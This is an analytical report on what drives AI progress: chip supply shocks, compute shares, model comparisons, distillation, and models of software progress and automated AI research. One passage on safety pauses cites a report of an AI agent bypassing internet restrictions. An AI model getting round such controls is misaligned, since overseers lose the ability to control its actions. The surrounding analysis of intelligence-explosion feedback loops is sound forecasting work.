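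Customer demand has been rising fast enough to make this conflict real. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. But companies can ration customers instead of taking chips from research. Axios reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. An expert interviewed in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* describes other methods, such as sending easy questions to a model that answers at once or making a smaller model the default. The number of people using a chatbot therefore doesn't show how much compute research has lost.

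Chips also suit some purposes better than others. According to Epoch AI, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6x over a recent year, while capacity measured in simple arithmetic grew 2.6x. The first measure accounts for memory and the connections between chips, which matter a great deal when a model generates long outputs. So even if a company had split its chips in the same way throughout that year, inference could have grown considerably faster than training.

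### Shocks to all drivers and to one

A shock hits many drivers if it affects an input that they share and can't easily replace. The table sorts some possible shocks by this test. The entries are judgements about direct effects, but most of these shocks would also have indirect effects.

| Shock | What it reduces first | Drivers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in investment | Orders for chips, then hiring and data budgets | All |
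| Memory shortage | Deliveries of new chips | All that rely on new chips, perhaps inference most |
| Export controls | Chips in the targeted country | All heavy users of chips there; possibly the reverse elsewhere |
| Widespread opposition to data centres | New sites | Very large training runs first, then other uses of chips |
| Surge in customer use | Chips left for research and training | Inference gains and the others lose |
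| Loss of access to a body of text | Training data | Mainly data |
| Departure of leading researchers | Skilled labour | Mainly algorithms |

**A fall in investment** would affect the most drivers, because money also pays for the people who write practice tasks or make software run faster. But its full effect would take time. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of the stock at the end of that year was new. If additions had then stayed at the 2025 level, the stock would still have grown by 67% in the following year and 40% in the year after. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis put spending at about $600 billion for the largest cloud companies and about $1 trillion for the whole supply chain. He noted that only part of this pays for compute that starts running in the same year, so the rest is for later capacity. A recovery in investment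 would also take time to produce more chips.

A memory shortage would affect Nvidia, Google and Amazon at once, because their chips all need high-bandwidth memory from the same few suppliers. Switching to another chip designer would help a single buyer much more than it would help the industry. The shortage would at first do less harm to drivers that rely on people or existing documents, such as hand-built practice tasks and retrieval, but training on those tasks would still take chips.

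**Export controls** affect countries differently. Since October 2022, the United States has broadly restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, though it has changed the rules several times. About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Tighter controls simultaneously reduce the chips a Chinese developer can use for training, experiments and inference. But if supply rather than demand limits sales, other buyers can get the chips that China can't. Recent licensing rules for Nvidia's H200 chip reflect this trade-off. Exporters must show that sales to China won't reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*.

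Chinese developers can also reduce the effect of controls, though not eliminate it, by stockpiling, smuggling or using domestic chips. At the end of 2024, buyers other than the four big American designers took about 38% of the HBM supply, which Epoch AI considers consistent with reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling it before new restrictions. Smuggling may account for about a third of China's compute, although the estimate is very uncertain. Huawei makes its own AI chips through a separate supply chain, but its large data centre in Inner Mongolia has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest.

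**Local opposition** to a single data centre would mostly hurt the company that planned it, which could send the chips elsewhere. If many places refused large sites, training would probably suffer first. A big training run benefits from having many chips in one place, as Epoch AI notes, whereas a company can answer customers' questions from many smaller sites. A pause on new grid connections across a whole region would have a similar effect, delaying sites still waiting for power but not switching off chips already running.

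### Can buyers get around a shortage?

A company that needs more chips can often get them from another company. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The hourly price of renting AI chips has risen about 30% in the same year. Higher prices move chips to the buyers who value them most, and this happens much faster than building a factory. Suppliers can also remove a bottleneck within about two years when the technology allows it, as they did by expanding packaging.

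Frontier companies can still take over many chips that now serve other uses. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used an estimated 10–15% of the world's working AI compute, and the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. Much of the rest ran other companies' models or systems that choose social media posts and advertisements. OpenAI's compute has grown about 4x a year, while the world's stock grew about 3x in 2025. Frontier compute can therefore keep growing quickly for a while even if chip production slows.

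This reserve could run out soon. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies start with 20% of the world's compute, and their compute grows 4x a year while the world's grows 3x. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, their compute can't keep growing much faster than the world's. Compute for every driver at the frontier would then depend much more directly on the factories.

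Renting a competitor's data centre also adds no chips to the world's total, and some of the steps that do add chips are slow. CNAS says that extra manufacturing capacity takes years to build. According to TrendForce's *SK Chair Sees Memory Shortage Through 2030* (2026), SK Group aims to double its total wafer capacity over five years, which is only about 15% a year. If the computing capacity of new AI chips kept growing 2.5x a year, it would rise almost 100-fold in five years. Performance per chip has grown about 1.6x a year. At that rate it would rise about 10-fold in five years, so manufacturers would still have to make roughly nine times as many chips.

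Memory makers could meet part of this demand by using more wafers for HBM and fewer for phones and computers, or by storing more data on each wafer. Samsung and Micron might also expand faster than SK Hynix. But the growth of AI compute will have to slow, however much buyers are willing to pay, unless these changes together allow about nine times as many AI chips or designers find a way to use less memory in each.

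## What happened when one driver moved without the others?

Compute, algorithms and data have mostly grown together, but in a few cases they diverged. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier with far fewer advanced chips. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, has the largest published estimate of training compute of any model, but it did not take a clear lead.

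The table shows estimates of training compute and ECI scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026, except for o1's compute, which is a guess from an Epoch AI newsletter.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence in the compute estimate | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 126.0 |
| Grok-2 | August 2024 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | Confident | 130.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 4 × 10²⁵ | Guess | 142.8 |
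| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 139.9 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | Likely | 139.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | Likely | 137.7 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 146.5 |

Interpreting these numbers requires a rough estimate of how much the index score rises with compute. In the same data, the largest Llama 3.1 model used 32 times the compute of the smallest and scored 13.5 points higher, or about 9 points for each tenfold increase in compute. This rate is rough because the interval around the smallest model's score is 16 points wide, but it is good enough for comparing large differences.

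### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

GPT-5 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 with about a sixth of the training compute. At the Llama rate, that cut in compute should have lowered the score by about 7 points, so the other changes added about 19 points. That gain is equivalent to roughly 130 times the compute, and OpenAI made the changes in less than six months. Even at 10x a year, software progress would have amounted to only about 3x in that time.

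Most of this gap comes from comparing GPT-4.5, which answered directly, with GPT-5, which can reason first. OpenAI's first full reasoning model, o1, came out two months before GPT-4.5 and scored 5 points higher. From o1 to GPT-5, the score rose by 7 points in eight months while training compute grew perhaps 1.7x. At the Llama rate, that implies software progress of about 7x a year, which is well within the usual estimates, so the unusual event was the arrival of reasoning models.

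Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains how new reinforcement-learning methods changed the use of compute. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The new methods made extra post-training much more valuable. As an illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance with $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training.

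Because post-training started from such a small base, it could also grow quickly without much effect on the total. If the developer keeps pre-training at $200 million and raises post-training tenfold, from $2 million to $20 million, total spending rises by only 9%. An estimate of total training compute would therefore hardly reflect the growth in the part that mattered most. Another tenfold increase would almost double the total. Epoch AI therefore expected this period to last not much more than a year, after which training compute would start growing quickly again. Its May 2026 data give no compute estimates for GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, so they don't show whether that has happened.

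Public estimates of training compute also leave out experiments and inference. OpenAI's R&D compute spending seems to have nearly doubled in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 also used more compute per answer when it reasoned at length. Epoch AI lists the same ECI score for GPT-5 at medium and high reasoning effort, so the index can't show how much the longer reasoning contributed.

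Reinforcement learning is harder to separate from data. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o, and 18 months of gains came from post-training alone. If so, pre-training stayed fixed while reinforcement-learning compute, practice tasks and inference compute all increased. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, thinks better data probably explains most of the recent gains that came without much growth in training compute. But reinforcement learning needs both compute and tasks. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because it lacked the time, the experiment compute or the post-training data. Anthropic, its main competitor in coding, was also ahead, so OpenAI had reason not to wait.

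GPT-4.5 may also have been a weak model to compare with. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* extrapolated from eight Llama 3 models and found that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as its extra pre-training compute predicted. Its ECI score is consistent with this. GPT-4.5 used 18 times the compute of GPT-4, which should have added about 11 points, and it scored 12 points higher. But two years of better algorithms and data should have added several more points. Kourabi and Patel mention pre-training problems that OpenAI has since fixed. Josh You of Epoch AI says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model.

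Meanwhile, the best ECI score in the May 2026 data rose from 136.7 in September 2024 to 159.4 in April 2026, about 14 points a year. So progress didn't need ever larger final training runs during this period, but it still relied on growing compute for post-training, experiments and inference.

### Chinese and open-weight models

The best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, mostly come from Chinese companies. Several organisations have estimated how far these models trail the best closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested only their ability to carry out cyberattacks, as did a later comparison listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a broader set of benchmarks.

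| Comparison | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | ECI | 4 months |
| Chinese and American models since 2023 (Epoch AI) | ECI | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 (CAISI) | Several areas | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, mid-2026 (AISI) | Cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | Cyber only | 6 to 7 months |

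The four-month estimate depends on a lenient rule. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on resampled benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model has to score higher in the main calculation, the lag is six months. The average gap was 8 points, which is almost seven months of progress at the frontier's rate of 14 points a year.

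Public benchmarks may also overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models*, a forum post, found that the gap between open and closed models was almost twice as large on private benchmarks, although some outside companies that host open models may run them badly, which would exaggerate the difference. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 can do many of the same coding tasks as the leading closed models.

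A company can trail by only a few months even if progress depends strongly on compute. At the Llama rate, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good software would score 9 points less, close to the measured gap of 8, and would trail by about eight months. If both companies' compute then grew at the same rate, the lag would stay the same. Something like this may have happened between American and Chinese companies. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together, and weakly guesses that the overall gap in compute between the two countries' companies has been fairly stable.

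DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 9 points more than GPT-4.5 with about a ninetieth of the training compute. Plausible explanations include better methods, distillation, and more chips than outsiders knew about.

**Better methods.** Epoch AI doubts that companies with little compute innovate faster overall. A shortage of chips does give them a reason to try risky ideas that might save compute, and a failed run costs them less than it would a company training much larger models. DeepSeek, for example, has developed several well-known efficiency methods. But leading companies can run more experiments and pay junior researchers about twice as much, even after adjusting for living costs. Google produced the Transformer, and OpenAI produced the first reasoning models.

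Followers benefit more clearly from copying. Several companies released reasoning models within months of o1, some with several times less training compute. In biology, a small academic team nearly matched AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Such followers save compute partly because a better-equipped company has already shown what works.

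**Distillation**, in which one model learns from another's outputs, probably reduces the compute needed several-fold, according to Epoch AI, though the evidence is patchy and the gain varies greatly between benchmarks. It doesn't take much data. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distill R1 into smaller models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude, if Anthropic's accusations are correct. Distillation is less likely to replace the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to act in many different environments.

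Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to judge distillation from test results. In July 2026, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that K3 rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that it did much worse in a joint test by the British and American institutes. On tasks that involved exploiting flaws in Google's Chrome browser, K3 scored 32.2%, compared with 76.2% for the leading American models.

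The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain this contrast, because Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests for cyberattacks and Moonshot could not have collected many such answers. That is plausible, but K3 would show the same pattern if Moonshot had trained it less on cyber tasks. The exploit test also has only 41 tasks, and CAISI gives K3's overall cyber score a wider margin of error than other models' scores. Anastasios Angelopoulos, the head of the testing company Arena, told The Information that K3 is a challenge to the idea that Chinese companies mainly distil American models. K3 had come first on an Arena coding leaderboard, ahead of Fable 5, which would be surprising if it had only imitated Fable.

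**Access to chips** may have been better than it seemed. Kratsios also said that Moonshot had used servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips in Thailand, and another American official said that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's most advanced chip. The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* reports both claims and quotes a Chinese response that calls the accusations a smear. Schwartz's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* reports that the US Commerce Department is investigating. Hidden chips could have supported many more experiments, even if the estimates for the final training runs are right.

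Nobody can say how much each explanation contributed. But copying and distillation both depend on other companies' compute, so the Chinese models are poor evidence that the frontier could keep advancing at the same speed without more chips. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes between how long ago the leaders reached a follower's current level and how long the follower will take to reach the leaders' current level. A company that trails by six months could need much longer than that to match today's best model if it could no longer learn from the leaders.

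### Grok

In early 2025, Grok 3 had one of the largest training runs of any model, but it scored slightly lower on the ECI than DeepSeek-R1, which had come out a month earlier and was trained with a hundredth of the compute. R1 reasoned before answering, and the version of Grok 3 in the index apparently did not.

xAI did get something for its compute. Grok 3 used about 12 times as much as Grok-2 and scored 8 points more. The Llama rate predicts an increase of nearly 10 points, so compute alone could account for the whole improvement. The frontier gains 8 points in about seven months when all the drivers grow together.

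Five months later, Grok 4 gained another 8 points with only about 1.4 times the compute of Grok 3. The extra compute alone should have added little more than 1 point. Grok 4 was a reasoning model, so xAI's scores also rose quickly when it changed its methods as well as its compute.

No Grok model appears in Epoch AI's list of ECI record setters up to June 2026, but Grok 4 came very close. In the May 2026 data it scored 147.4, while OpenAI's o3, released three months earlier, scored 147.3. The difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in either score, so the two were effectively tied. GPT-5 passed both a month after Grok 4's release, with less than a seventh of Grok 4's estimated training compute. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, models that led the index typically kept the lead for about seven weeks.

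At the Llama rate, Grok 4's extra compute should have put it about 8 points ahead of GPT-5, but it scored almost 3 points lower. To explain this, GPT-5's software would have to be about 15 times as efficient as Grok 4's. That number is very uncertain because both compute estimates are speculative, but Epoch AI also thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size.

Too little information is public to say whether xAI's algorithms, data or use of post-training were responsible. The company may also have cared more about abilities that the index doesn't measure. It later decided to rent a whole data centre to Anthropic. It may simply have wanted the money, but the decision would also make sense if Anthropic could get more value from the same chips, as we would expect if compute is worth more to companies with better software.

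### Three cases and some short pauses

The three cases show that an advance doesn't always need a larger final training run, and that the company with the largest run doesn't always have the best model. They can't show how fast the frontier would advance if compute for training, experiments and inference all stopped growing, because that didn't happen in any of them.

The companies also chose these changes. OpenAI could accept a smaller final run because it had found a better way to use its compute, which is the kind of selection Whitfill warned about. If OpenAI had been forced to make the same cut a year earlier, before it had reasoning models, it would probably have lost much more capability. The cases are also well known because their results were surprising, so they may exaggerate how often one driver moves without the others.

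A training pause for safety reasons could be better evidence, since the company wouldn't be choosing it based on how good its algorithms were. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause, announced in August 2026, in the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release. It also reports that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run remained on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its use of riskier training environments. In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

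These pauses were too short for their effects to be measurable. At 14 points a year, the frontier advances by about half a point in two weeks, while the interval around GPT-5's score is 11 points wide. Models released during a pause also reflect months of earlier work, so any effect would appear later, when it would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between releases. During the August pause, researchers could still have used the time and the freed-up chips for other experiments. OpenAI's September pause had lasted less than three weeks by early October, and it covered evaluation and some inference as well as training. Even a much longer pause of that kind would mainly show what happens when several drivers stop together.

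## How do forecasts change if compute slows or AI does the research?

No pause or chip shortage has lasted long enough to show how a sustained slowdown in compute would affect software progress, so forecasters have to estimate the effect from a model of how research works. Most use an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth. The same equation also covers the case in which AI systems take over research and software progress speeds up.

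### The Jones equation

In the form that researchers apply to AI, the equation is

d*A*/d*t* = θ · *R*^λ · *A*¹⁻ᵝ

*A* is software efficiency, so doubling *A* halves the training compute needed for a given capability. The left side is the amount that research adds to *A* per year. *R* is the research input, which can be people, experiment compute or a combination of the two, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

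The exponent λ determines how much a larger research input increases progress at any one time. If λ is 1, doubling *R* doubles the year's progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling *R* increases the year's progress by only 41%, perhaps because more teams end up working on the same idea.

The exponent β determines how past discoveries affect new ones. If β is 0, a constant research effort improves software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, a constant effort adds the same absolute amount every year. For example, if efficiency rises from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4, the yearly improvement falls from 100% to 50% to 33%. Whenever β is above 0, ideas become harder to find, so it takes a growing effort to keep software improving by the same percentage each year.

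Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of software, θ · *R*^λ / *A*ᵝ. This rate stays constant only if *R*^λ and *A*ᵝ grow equally fast, which means that

*g*ₐ = (λ/β) · *g*ᵣ

where *g*ₐ is the growth rate of software efficiency and *g*ᵣ that of the research input, both in logarithms. In steady growth, software progress is therefore proportional to how fast the research input grows. The size of the input doesn't matter. The ratio λ/β is the return to research. If it is 1 and the research input triples every year, software efficiency triples every year too.

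A one-time increase in research input speeds up software progress only temporarily. Suppose the return is 1 and a company doubles its research input once, after which the input grows at its old rate. The company's software eventually becomes twice as efficient as it would otherwise have been, but then improves no faster than before. If software improves 3x a year, the company ends up less than eight months ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

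### A slowdown in compute

Suppose training and experiment compute each grow 4x a year and software efficiency grows 3x, so effective compute grows 12x. Now suppose growth in both kinds of compute slows to 2x a year, which is half as fast in logarithms. The table shows how long effective compute takes to grow a million-fold under different assumptions about software.

| Assumption | Software per year | Effective compute per year | Time to grow a million-fold |
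|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 3x | 12x | 5.6 years |
| Software doesn't depend on compute | 3x | 6x | 7.7 years |
| Research uses compute and people | 2.2x | 4.3x | 9.4 years |
| Research uses compute alone | 1.7x | 3.5x | 11.1 years |

A forecaster who treats software progress as independent of compute would expect a delay of about two years. If experiment compute is the only research input, the delay is about five and a half years, because software growth falls from 3x to the square root of 3, or about 1.7x.

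The third row uses figures that Whitfill and colleagues cite for OpenAI, where staff grows 1.6x a year and labour has about two-thirds of the weight in research. It assumes that hiring continues at the same pace and that the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 1. If the two are strong complements, which the evidence on research budgets doesn't rule out, the slower-growing input sets the long-run pace. In these figures, staff grows more slowly than compute both before and after the slowdown, so slower compute growth would reduce software growth by less than the third row shows. If companies cut hiring along with chips, the result would be closer to the last row.

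These are long-run rates. Software growth declines gradually when compute growth falls, because researchers still have more experiment compute than they had the year before. The speed of the decline depends on β, whose value is not well known. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a range of 0.3 to 1. The next table uses both ends of that range and assumes that compute is the only research input.

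| Year after the slowdown | Software growth if β = 1 | Software growth if β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5x | 2.8x |
| 2 | 2.0x | 2.5x |
| 3 | 1.9x | 2.3x |
| 5 | 1.8x | 2.1x |
| Long run | 1.7x | 1.7x |

With this adjustment, effective compute takes 10.6 years to grow a million-fold if β is 1, and 9.6 years if β is 0.3. Whitfill and colleagues ignore the adjustment because they expect software growth to move halfway to its new rate within months. That seems reasonable for a high β. If β is 0.3, software growth would still be well above its long-run rate after five years, so a steady-state forecast would overstate the delay from a short slowdown.

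### Delays to longer time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues use this reasoning to forecast METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI agents can complete at a given success rate. They assume that experiment compute is the only research input and that training and experiments keep constant shares of total R&D compute. Effective compute then grows in proportion to total compute. Because both the horizon and OpenAI's R&D compute grew at fairly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, they conclude that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to compute's, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of the horizon.

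The slowdown scenario is based on OpenAI's own projections of its computing costs up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. It assumes that compute keeps growing at the 2029–2030 rate afterwards, and that FLOP per dollar keeps increasing as it did from 2018 to 2025. In this scenario, compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then more slowly.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the past trend |
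|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% success, if returns to compute diminish | 7 years |

More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown starts. If growth halves three years from now, a milestone that would have taken four years will take five, and one that would have taken eight will take 13. The last row of the table accounts for a possible pattern in the Llama and Qwen data, in which each increase in compute lengthens the horizon by less than the one before. Whitfill and colleagues regard the evidence for this pattern as weak, but including it more than triples the delay to one-week tasks.

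If human researchers contribute to progress as well as compute, halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because training compute raises capability directly, whatever happens to research, and because OpenAI's staff has grown much more slowly than its compute.

Recent progress is hard to reconcile with strict proportionality. Whitfill and colleagues worked with a horizon that doubled every seven months, or about 3.3x a year. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a doubling time of about four months since companies began to scale up reinforcement learning, or 8x a year. Yet OpenAI's R&D compute grew perhaps 2.3x in 2025, so the horizon grew faster while compute growth, if anything, slowed. The arrival of reasoning models is a likely explanation. If so, proportionality could still hold over a decade, but it would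 be a poor guide to any two or three years.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) predicts a milder slowdown in the growth of time horizons if compute is limited, because companies would offset part of the loss by investing more in algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues' main model excludes this response, since extra money for researchers has no effect in it. But the response would help only to the extent that more researchers can make up for fewer experiments.

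Whitfill and colleagues also leave out that some algorithms may help less when training runs are smaller. If so, a slowdown in compute would reduce both the number of new ideas and the benefit of each one. Forethought applies this to deliberate limits on compute. One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also restrict research on algorithms, since the compute needed for a given capability has been falling about threefold a year. After five years at that rate, a training run at the cap could match one that would take 243 times as much compute today. But Forethought estimates that efficiency would double only every 13 months if compute were fixed, which would make the factor about 25. A cap on compute might therefore depend less on research restrictions than the proposal assumes. Forethought also expects attempts to hold back algorithms to work poorly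 while compute keeps growing, because larger training runs make scale-dependent ideas easier to notice.

### When AI systems contribute to research

If AI systems do useful research, each software improvement adds to the research effort behind the next one. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this would lead to a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up even though human labour, chips and other outside inputs stay constant. This is a weaker condition than an intelligence explosion, which they define as capability becoming infinite in finite time.

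The feedback loop has three links. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. (These differ from the elasticity of substitution.)

The strength of the loop is the product of its three effects. Suppose a 1% improvement in algorithms raises capability by 2%, each 1% of capability adds 0.3% to research effort, and each 1% of research effort eventually improves algorithms by 1%. The product is 2 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.6, so the original 1% improvement leads to a further 0.6%, which leads to 0.36%, and so on. The total, including the original 1%, approaches 2.5%. The loop amplifies progress but can't sustain it alone. If each 1% of capability added 0.6% to research effort instead, the product would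 be 1.2 and each round of improvement would be larger than the last.

Because the links multiply, one weak link can also stop the loop. Even a brilliant AI researcher adds little if every idea has to wait for chips. While the product stays below 1, long-run growth still depends on outside inputs. If growth in human labour and compute halved, long-run software growth in the model would also halve, even with AI systems doing much of the research.

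### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They estimate the return to research at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort each seem to have grown roughly 3x a year. The ECI rises by about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, and they assume that it responds equally to better algorithms. For the product to exceed 1, each ECI point must add at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet that threshold, adopting it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

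They estimate that the actual effect is about 9% per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey for the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

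Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4x to 2x, which would be only 2% to 4% per point. Engineers' productivity also differs from research effort, because experiments need compute as well as people. If AI makes engineers four times as fast but they still wait as long for chips, research speeds up by less than four times.

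However, 9% is an average over a period in which AI systems became much more useful. If all of the fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each of those points would have added 17% in logarithms, or 19% in ordinary percentages, and the loop would already have passed the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues cite some evidence that the effect is growing. In an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview's choices beat those of human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

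Passing the threshold wouldn't guarantee lasting acceleration, because the links can weaken. Suppose training takes 50 units of compute for one process and 50 for another, and AI systems can improve only the second. If they make it ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 55. Another tenfold improvement reduces the total only to 50.5. Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration that fades in this way a "growth spurt". They expect AI systems to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new model designs.

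A loop could also accelerate research without accelerating much else. An AI system might become extremely good at optimising training code while improving only slowly at jobs where success is harder to measure. A forecast of automated AI research would then poorly predict the automation of office work, although discoveries in one area could spread to the other.

Cunningham and colleagues add a second technical loop through inference. More efficient inference lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who can then improve both training and inference. This could push the loops' combined strength above 1 even if the main loop is too weak alone. METR's tests with the NanoGPT speedrun suggest that the main loop is still weak, because agents soon stopped finding improvements.

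### A more favourable estimate

In a 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made a more favourable case for a software intelligence explosion. Epoch AI explains that this debate centres on the return to research when AI systems do all the work. If the return is *r*, doubling the total research effort to date multiplies software efficiency by 2^*r*.

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and each doubling of software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. Suppose also that the first doubling takes six months. If *r* is 2, the second takes about four months and the third about three. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes six months. If *r* is 0.5, the second takes 12 months and the third 24. Published estimates of *r* lie on both sides of 1, with wide uncertainty.

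Eth and Davidson argue that these estimates are too low because they assume that software improves only 3x a year. Anson Ho, whose best guess is 10x, agrees in Epoch AI's newsletter. If research effort grew at the same rate in both cases, replacing 3x with 10x would roughly double *r*. Counting only the number of AI researchers may also understate the effect, because better software can make each one more capable. AI Futures Project notes that related work by Davidson and Tom Houlden raises its estimates for this reason.

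The main reply is that part of the measured progress came from larger training runs, and that part wouldn't continue on a fixed stock of chips. Ho writes that he knows of no model of the intelligence explosion that accounts for this. Including experiment compute in a model isn't enough, because a company could have plenty of chips for experiments and still be unable to train an AI system large enough to benefit from the results.

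Both corrections matter for Cunningham and colleagues' threshold. The table's second column is the share of software progress, measured in logarithms, that would have happened without larger training runs. Forethought's comparison of growing and fixed compute suggests a share of roughly one half. In the other entries, research effort still grows 3x a year.

| Measured software progress | Share without larger runs | Return to research | Research effort each ECI point must add |
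|---|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | All | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3x a year | Half | 0.5 | 31% |
| 10x a year | All | 2.1 | 7% |
| 10x a year | Half | 1.0 | 15% |

With Ho's faster rate and no correction for scale, the estimated 9% would already exceed the threshold. With both corrections, the threshold returns to 15%. Whether current AI systems are close to a self-sustaining acceleration therefore depends as much on how fast software progressed in the past as on how useful these systems are to researchers.

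Automated researchers might get around a shortage of training compute by finding algorithms that work well in small runs, or many modest improvements that help at every scale. Ho thinks both are probably hard, since human researchers would otherwise have found more of them. That argument is weaker if human researchers had little reason to look while companies kept buying more chips. Automated researchers could also improve the data. Ho suggests that AI systems might drive an explosion in AI progress just by building better reinforcement-learning environments, though he doesn't know how far this could go.

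Ho considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than he did before studying the evidence, but doesn't rule it out. He gives about a 15% chance to a gain in software efficiency of at least 100,000-fold within a year. In an August 2025 survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%.

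### Revenue and investment

The calculations so far hold the supply of chips constant. But better AI systems earn more money, which companies can spend on chips and data for larger training runs, and these make the next systems more capable. This loop can work even if algorithms never improve. It can also relieve the shortage of compute that limits automated research, although new factories and data centres take much longer to build than new software.

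Cunningham and colleagues find that for an acceleration, the strengths of the separate loops must add up to more than 1. One loop runs through algorithms, as described above. Two others run through revenue, one to larger training runs and more data, and the other to more compute for research. Several loops that are too weak individually could therefore cause an acceleration together.

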